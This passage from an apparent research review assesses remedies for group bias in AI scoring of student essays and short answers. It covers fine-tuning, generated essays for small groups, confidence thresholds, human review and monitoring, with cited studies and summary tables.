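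Removing names and background details takes almost no effort and stops the scorer from reacting to them directly. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (2025) notes that a teacher can rerun a prompt on the same answer without telling the model who wrote it, but the study didn't test whether this reduces favouritism. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), a trial registered in January, examines how students' names affect teachers' marks and how AI tools interact with that bias, but no results appear to be public yet.

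The writing itself still contains clues to a student's race or ethnicity. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small language model to guess it from an essay alone. The model was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always guessing "White". That is only a modest improvement, but it means a scorer can still respond to features that differ between groups. Schools should also keep group data in a separate file, because they can't check for group bias without it.

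### Instructions, examples and fine-tuning

Instructions are easy to add but unreliable. Telling Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 to ignore style didn't stop them from marking down informal essays. Scored examples give a model more guidance because they show what a 2 or a 4 looks like.

In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) compared prompts for grading exam answers from a data mining course. With a basic prompt and no examples, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with the human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.289. Five examples raised it to 0.603, but more than five lowered it. Detailed instructions raised QWK to 0.477 without examples, but with five examples the basic prompt did better than the detailed one.

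Better overall agreement can still leave a gap between groups. In Huang and Wilson's study, examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement (QWK) from 0.46 to 0.72, but agreement remained lower for English learners. The choice of examples probably matters, so a teacher should include a correct answer written in everyday language.

In Raikote and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning raised QWK further, to 0.669 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.677 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the Llama model gave 1.87 marks too many on average.

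Training took about 90 minutes on two graphics cards, so the main burden is obtaining the 3,770 marked answers it required. The fine-tuned models' QWK was on average 0.25 lower on the final test, which included new questions, than on the answers used to tune them. A school that changes its questions every year may need newly marked answers each time.

Fine-tuning can make a model more familiar with rare wording, but only if the training set contains enough of it. Guo and colleagues' science results suggest that the balance between groups matters mainly when English learners have written few answers, which is also when the model has too little data to learn from. A representative training set also can't remove a prejudice that the human markers share.

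### Generated essays for under-represented groups

When a group has written few essays, developers can ask a language model to write more. Badola and colleagues at ETS tested this with essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, using 10,875 for training and 2,000 to check the results. White students had written 47% of the training essays, Hispanic students 28%, Black students 17%, and Asian students and all others about 4% each.

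The team showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays at a time, all with the same score and by students from one group. The prompt asked the model to infer the writers' race or ethnicity, then write new essays in the same style that deserved the same score. The team made 4,800 requests to each model, which could have produced 14,400 essays per model, and got about 5,000 usable essays from GPT-4 and 5,500 from GPT-4o.

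The models guessed the group correctly for about a third of these essays, compared with a fifth for random guessing. GPT-4 tended to guess "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", regardless of the essay. The team therefore split the generated essays by whether the guess was right, and left out those based on White students' writing. This made four sets of about 1,200 to 3,000 essays each. They trained a small scorer on the students' essays alone, and again with each set added separately.

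The table shows the standardised mean difference (SMD) for each group. A positive number means the scorer gave higher marks than people did.

| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, right guesses | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
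| Plus GPT-4, wrong guesses | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Plus GPT-4o, right guesses | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Plus GPT-4o, wrong guesses | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

After the team added generated essays, every group's standardized mean difference (SMD) moved from outside the usual limit of 0.10 to inside it. The scorer became less lenient, which the team describes as reducing bias. But the gap between groups didn't shrink, and White students' SMD fell too, although the team added no essays for them. The effect was much like deducting points from everyone's score.

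Adding generated essays changed overall agreement (QWK) little, from 0.826 to between 0.825 and 0.833. The best set, GPT-4o's essays with wrong guesses, raised QWK from 0.806 to 0.834 for Asian students and from 0.808 to 0.825 for Black students, but left it at about 0.81 for Hispanic students. GPT-4's essays with right guesses slightly lowered QWK for Black and Hispanic students.

The team doesn't know why the SMDs fell. One possibility is that GPT-4 and GPT-4o write fluently even when asked for a weak essay. A scorer trained on fluent essays labelled 2 might then require better prose for each score. Nobody scored the generated essays, so their labels are only the scores the team requested. The team could have tested whether the group mattered by making a comparison with the same number of generated essays unconnected to any group.

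The figures for small groups are also imprecise. Only 98 of the 2,000 essays were by Asian students, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so chance could explain the wider gaps in the last two rows. The team used the same 2,000 essays to choose the best version of each scorer, so all the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new essays.

### Training a model to treat dialects alike

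Developers can also train a model to give two versions of the same text the same score. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with one tweet in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and one in standard American English. Llama 3.1 8B rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and incoherence. The team then fine-tuned the model to give both tweets in a pair the ratings it had given the standard version.

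When the trained model rated tweets one at a time, the average difference between dialects shrank for about half of the traits. When it rated the two versions of a tweet side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Side-by-side rating had already increased the bias before training, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size was 52% larger than when it saw each tweet alone.

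The training may have carried over badly because it used ratings of single tweets. A model can learn to give both versions of a tweet the same score without learning to ignore dialect when it compares them directly. This matters for schools that rank work by having a model choose the better of two answers. A developer would need to train and test the model on such comparisons as well as on single scores.

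A prompt asking for fair ratings sometimes worked better than the training, but its effect varied with the wording and from run to run. None of these ratings were marks for students' work. The training needs two versions of every text and treats the standard version's rating as correct, so any error in that rating passes to both versions.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a method that doesn't retrain the model. Researchers ran 7,000 pairs of texts through each of six open models and recorded the internal activations, the numbers a model calculates as it reads. Subtracting the activations for standard English from those for AAVE and averaging the results gave a "dialect direction" for each layer. While the model was running, they added some of that direction to four layers:

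$$h' = h + \beta\,w\,\hat{v}$$

Here *h* is a layer's activations, *v̂* is the dialect direction, *w* is larger for layers that matter more, and *β* sets the overall strength. Without this change, all six models tended to prefer standard English continuations even after text in AAVE. The change shifted this preference about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and fine-tuning.

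A model that is more likely to continue a text in AAVE won't necessarily score AAVE answers fairly, and nobody appears to have tested the method on scoring. The method also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which a school using an ordinary chatbot doesn't have.

### Correcting a steady offset

If a scorer is consistently harsh, a school can have people mark a sample of the answers, calculate the average difference and add it to every machine score. Kucia and colleagues recommend this for essay scoring, though they didn't test the corrected scores. To find how many human-marked essays it takes to detect a consistent difference, they started with five and added five at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the average difference excluded zero.

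The median was five essays on two of the three collections and ten on the third. The largest number was 1,460, for a model whose marks were only about 0.05 points below the human marks. Offsets that small are hard to detect, but they also matter less.

Detecting an offset is easier than measuring it well enough to correct it. If *s* is the spread of the differences between machine and human marks and *n* is the number of essays, the margin of error is about:

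$$\text{margin} = \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a spread of 0.8 points, the margin of error is 0.50 points for ten essays and 0.16 for 100. A school that corrected a harsh scorer using ten essays could easily make it too lenient. Each trait also needs its own correction, because a model can be much harsher on grammar than on cohesion.

One correction for everyone can't close a gap between groups. Suppose a scorer gives group A 0.3 points too few and group B 0.6 too few, and the groups are the same size. The average error is −0.45, so the school adds 0.45 to every score:

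| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error before correction | −0.30 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Error after adding 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

The overall average is now right, but group B is still 0.3 points worse off than group A. If group B made up only a tenth of the students, the average error would be −0.33. Adding 0.33 to every score would leave group A's scores almost exactly right and group B's still 0.27 points too low.

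Adding 0.3 to group A's scores and 0.6 to group B's would close the gap, but identical essays could then get different marks depending on the writer's group. The correction would also be wrong for many individuals. A member of group B who makes none of the mistakes that the model overpenalises would gain 0.6 points without having lost any to the model's bias. If the gap came from prejudiced or noisy human marks, the correction would build that error into the scores.

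Such corrections also raise legal problems. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting employment-test scores by race, sex or national origin. The ban doesn't cover school tests, but a public school that added marks by race would have to justify doing so, and US courts rarely accept such a justification. Corrections by first language raise similar concerns, because first language is often closely tied to national origin.

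A better solution is to correct the cause with one rule for everyone. Suppose the model takes off 0.1 points for each grammar mistake in a test that isn't meant to measure grammar, and that students average three mistakes in group A and six in group B. Giving back 0.1 points per mistake removes both errors:

$$-0.3 + 3(0.1) = 0 \qquad -0.6 + 6(0.1) = 0$$

The hard part of reducing bias is finding its cause. A model may be responding to a mixture of features that nobody has identified, rather than to something easy to count, such as grammar mistakes.

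An offset also can't correct scores that bunch in the middle, as they did for the university psychology essays. Adding points to every essay would help the best students but further inflate the marks of weaker essays, which tend to be too high already. Stretching the scale would spread the marks out, but it would also enlarge the random errors.

Some scoring errors are not consistently too high or too low, so adjusting every mark by the same amount does little to correct them. On one collection of essays by English learners, Llama 3.1 70B's content marks averaged only 0.18 points above the human average, but quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, was 0.39. Subtracting 0.18 from every mark would leave most of the disagreement in place.

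### Sending uncertain answers to people

A school can accept a machine mark only when the model's confidence is at or above a set threshold, such as 0.8, and have people mark the remaining answers. A higher threshold makes the accepted marks more accurate but leaves people with more to mark.

The confidence has to mean something for this to work. Of the answers a model marks with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Before adjustment, Raikote and colleagues' fine-tuned models often gave confidence near 0.99 even when they were wrong. The team rescaled the confidence with a number *T*, chosen using answers that people had already marked:

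$$P(\text{mark } g) = \frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_h e^{z_h/T}}$$

Here *z* measures how strongly the model favours each mark. Suppose *z* is 0, 1 and 4 for the marks 0, 1 and 2 on the puddle question. With *T* = 1, the model gives two marks with 94% confidence. With *T* = 2, it still gives two marks, but with 74% confidence, so a threshold of 0.8 sends the answer to a teacher. The best *T* ranged from 0.34 to 1.82 across three datasets, so a school can't copy the setting from another test.

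On the data mining exam, the system accepted 35% of answers. QWK was 0.882 on those and 0.535 on the answers it sent to people, so it did identify the harder ones. But it accepted only about 46 answers, and the team simulated the human corrections from existing marks. On a set of primary-school science answers, QWK for the accepted answers never rose above 0.764, even though the system sent more than half to people.

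Other ways of measuring confidence give mixed results. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models and found that asking a model to state its confidence worked better than checking whether repeated runs agreed. But 86% of the confidence values, whether stated by the models or taken from their own probabilities, were above 0.8, while the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. With stated confidence, the larger models could mark only 4% of chemistry answers, 17% of electronics answers and 31% of school science answers at 90% accuracy.

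Agreement between repeated runs was also a weak guide to accuracy for Deng and colleagues. They had Qwen 2.5 72B mark each answer ten times and accepted only marks on which enough runs agreed. With five categories, the strictest setting raised accuracy from 59% to 64% but left 46% of the answers for people to mark.

Human marks on similar answers help more. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) combined three measures of a model's confidence with a measure of how much human marks varied on similar answers. On school science answers, gpt-oss-20b was right 70% of the time. When the team held back the least certain 40% of answers, it was right on about 90% of the rest. Out of 100 answers, the model would make about six mistakes instead of 30, but people would have to mark the 40 held back.

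### Why unusual answers can slip through

A model can be confident about an answer unlike any it has seen, because its confidence only compares the possible marks with one another. Adding the same amount *k* to the value for every mark makes no difference:

$$\frac{e^{z_g+k}}{\sum_h e^{z_h+k}} = \frac{e^{z_g}}{\sum_h e^{z_h}}$$

Suppose the phrase "get zippy" in a student's answer makes the model assign every mark a much lower likelihood, but a low mark is still the most likely. The model's confidence in that low mark can be as high as it is for a familiar wrong answer, and running the model again may only repeat the mistake.

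Cong and colleagues' method has a similar gap because it assigns each new answer to the nearest group of similar answers, even if that group is far away. An original explanation could land near a group of uniformly wrong answers and look like an easy case. Schools therefore need a separate check for unfamiliar answers, based on how far each answer is from earlier ones or, as in Texas, how many of its words are missing from the training answers.

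Confidence thresholds can also widen the differences between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that, outside education, holding back low-confidence cases sometimes lowered accuracy for the groups that a model already served worst. Suppose a model marks 70 of 100 English learners' answers correctly, and is unsure about 18 of those marks but only 2 of the 30 it got wrong. Holding back those 20 leaves 52 correct marks out of 80, so accuracy falls from 70% to 65%.

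Students from small groups may also wait longer for their results. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a confidence threshold holds back decisions about the smallest groups most often, because models have less data about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can add to existing inequalities. More human marking could benefit these students, but only if the markers are fairer than the model.

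Besides confidence, another reason to involve a person is that an error of two marks on a 20-mark exam can change a student's grade. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* therefore recommends that software not replace the instructor for students near a grade boundary.

### Reviewers who see the machine's score

Human review helps less if the reviewer trusts the machine too much. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and the others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that the score came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system.

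When the suggested score was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from AI. In the team's regression, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested score was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference.

The teachers were therefore slowest to correct machine marks that were too low, the kind of error that hurts students with unusual wording. The task was also easier than real marking, because they had a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. But no real student's grade depended on their decision, and teachers might take more care when one does.

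The average error was well over a point even when the teachers thought a colleague had given the score. This suggests that seeing any wrong score can pull a reviewer towards it, though the experiment had no group that marked without seeing a score. Hiding the machine's score until the reviewer has chosen a mark removes this influence, but it saves less time because the reviewer has to mark the answer from scratch.

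### Monitoring and appeals

Reviewing only low-confidence answers would never reveal mistakes in high-confidence ones. A school therefore also needs people to mark a random sample that includes high-confidence answers, without seeing the software's scores. If the differences between machine and human marks have half the spread of the marks, it takes about 100 sampled answers from each group to measure that group's SMD to within 0.10. The school has to repeat the check whenever the model, prompt or type of question changes.

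Monitoring can reveal a gap but doesn't correct anyone's mark. Appeals correct marks only for students whose families or schools ask, unless reviews near a grade boundary are automatic, as in Texas. The reviewer in an appeal should mark the answer before seeing the original score.

The table rates the evidence that each remedy reduces bias in scoring, which is often weaker than the evidence that it improves agreement.

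| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marks for content and language | Reactions to wording | Rewriting rubrics | Weak: simpler decisions improve agreement, but the effect on bias is untested |
| Several reference answers | Missed paraphrases | Collecting correct answers | Moderate for very short answers, weak for longer ones |
| Removing names and background | Direct reactions to identity | Very low | Strong for the details removed, none for clues in the writing |
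| Instructions to ignore style | Reactions to wording | Very low | Weak: large penalties remained |
| Scored examples in the prompt | Wrong marking standard | A few marked answers per question | Strong for agreement, weak for group gaps |
| Fine-tuning on representative answers | Wrong marking standard and unfamiliar wording | Thousands of marked answers | Strong for agreement, mixed for group gaps |
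| Generated essays for small groups | Leniency towards everyone, in the ETS study | Thousands of model requests | Weak: one study, and the gap between groups didn't shrink |
| Fairness training for dialect | Reactions to dialect | Paired texts and retraining | Weak: mixed results on tweets, worse side by side |
| Adjusting internal activations | Preference for standard English | Access to the model's internals | Untested on scoring |
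| One offset for everyone | Steady harshness or leniency | About 100 human-marked answers per trait | Strong for the average by arithmetic, no effect on group gaps |
| Sending uncertain answers to people | Errors on difficult answers | People mark 40% or more of the answers | Moderate for accuracy, but can widen group gaps |
| Review without the machine's score | Deference to the machine | Full marking time | Moderate but indirect: one large experiment |
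| Monitoring by group | Any measurable group gap | About 100 double-marked answers per group | Strong for finding gaps, but doesn't correct them |
| Appeals | Individual marks that are too low | Staff time and sometimes fees | Strong for students who appeal, none for those who don't |
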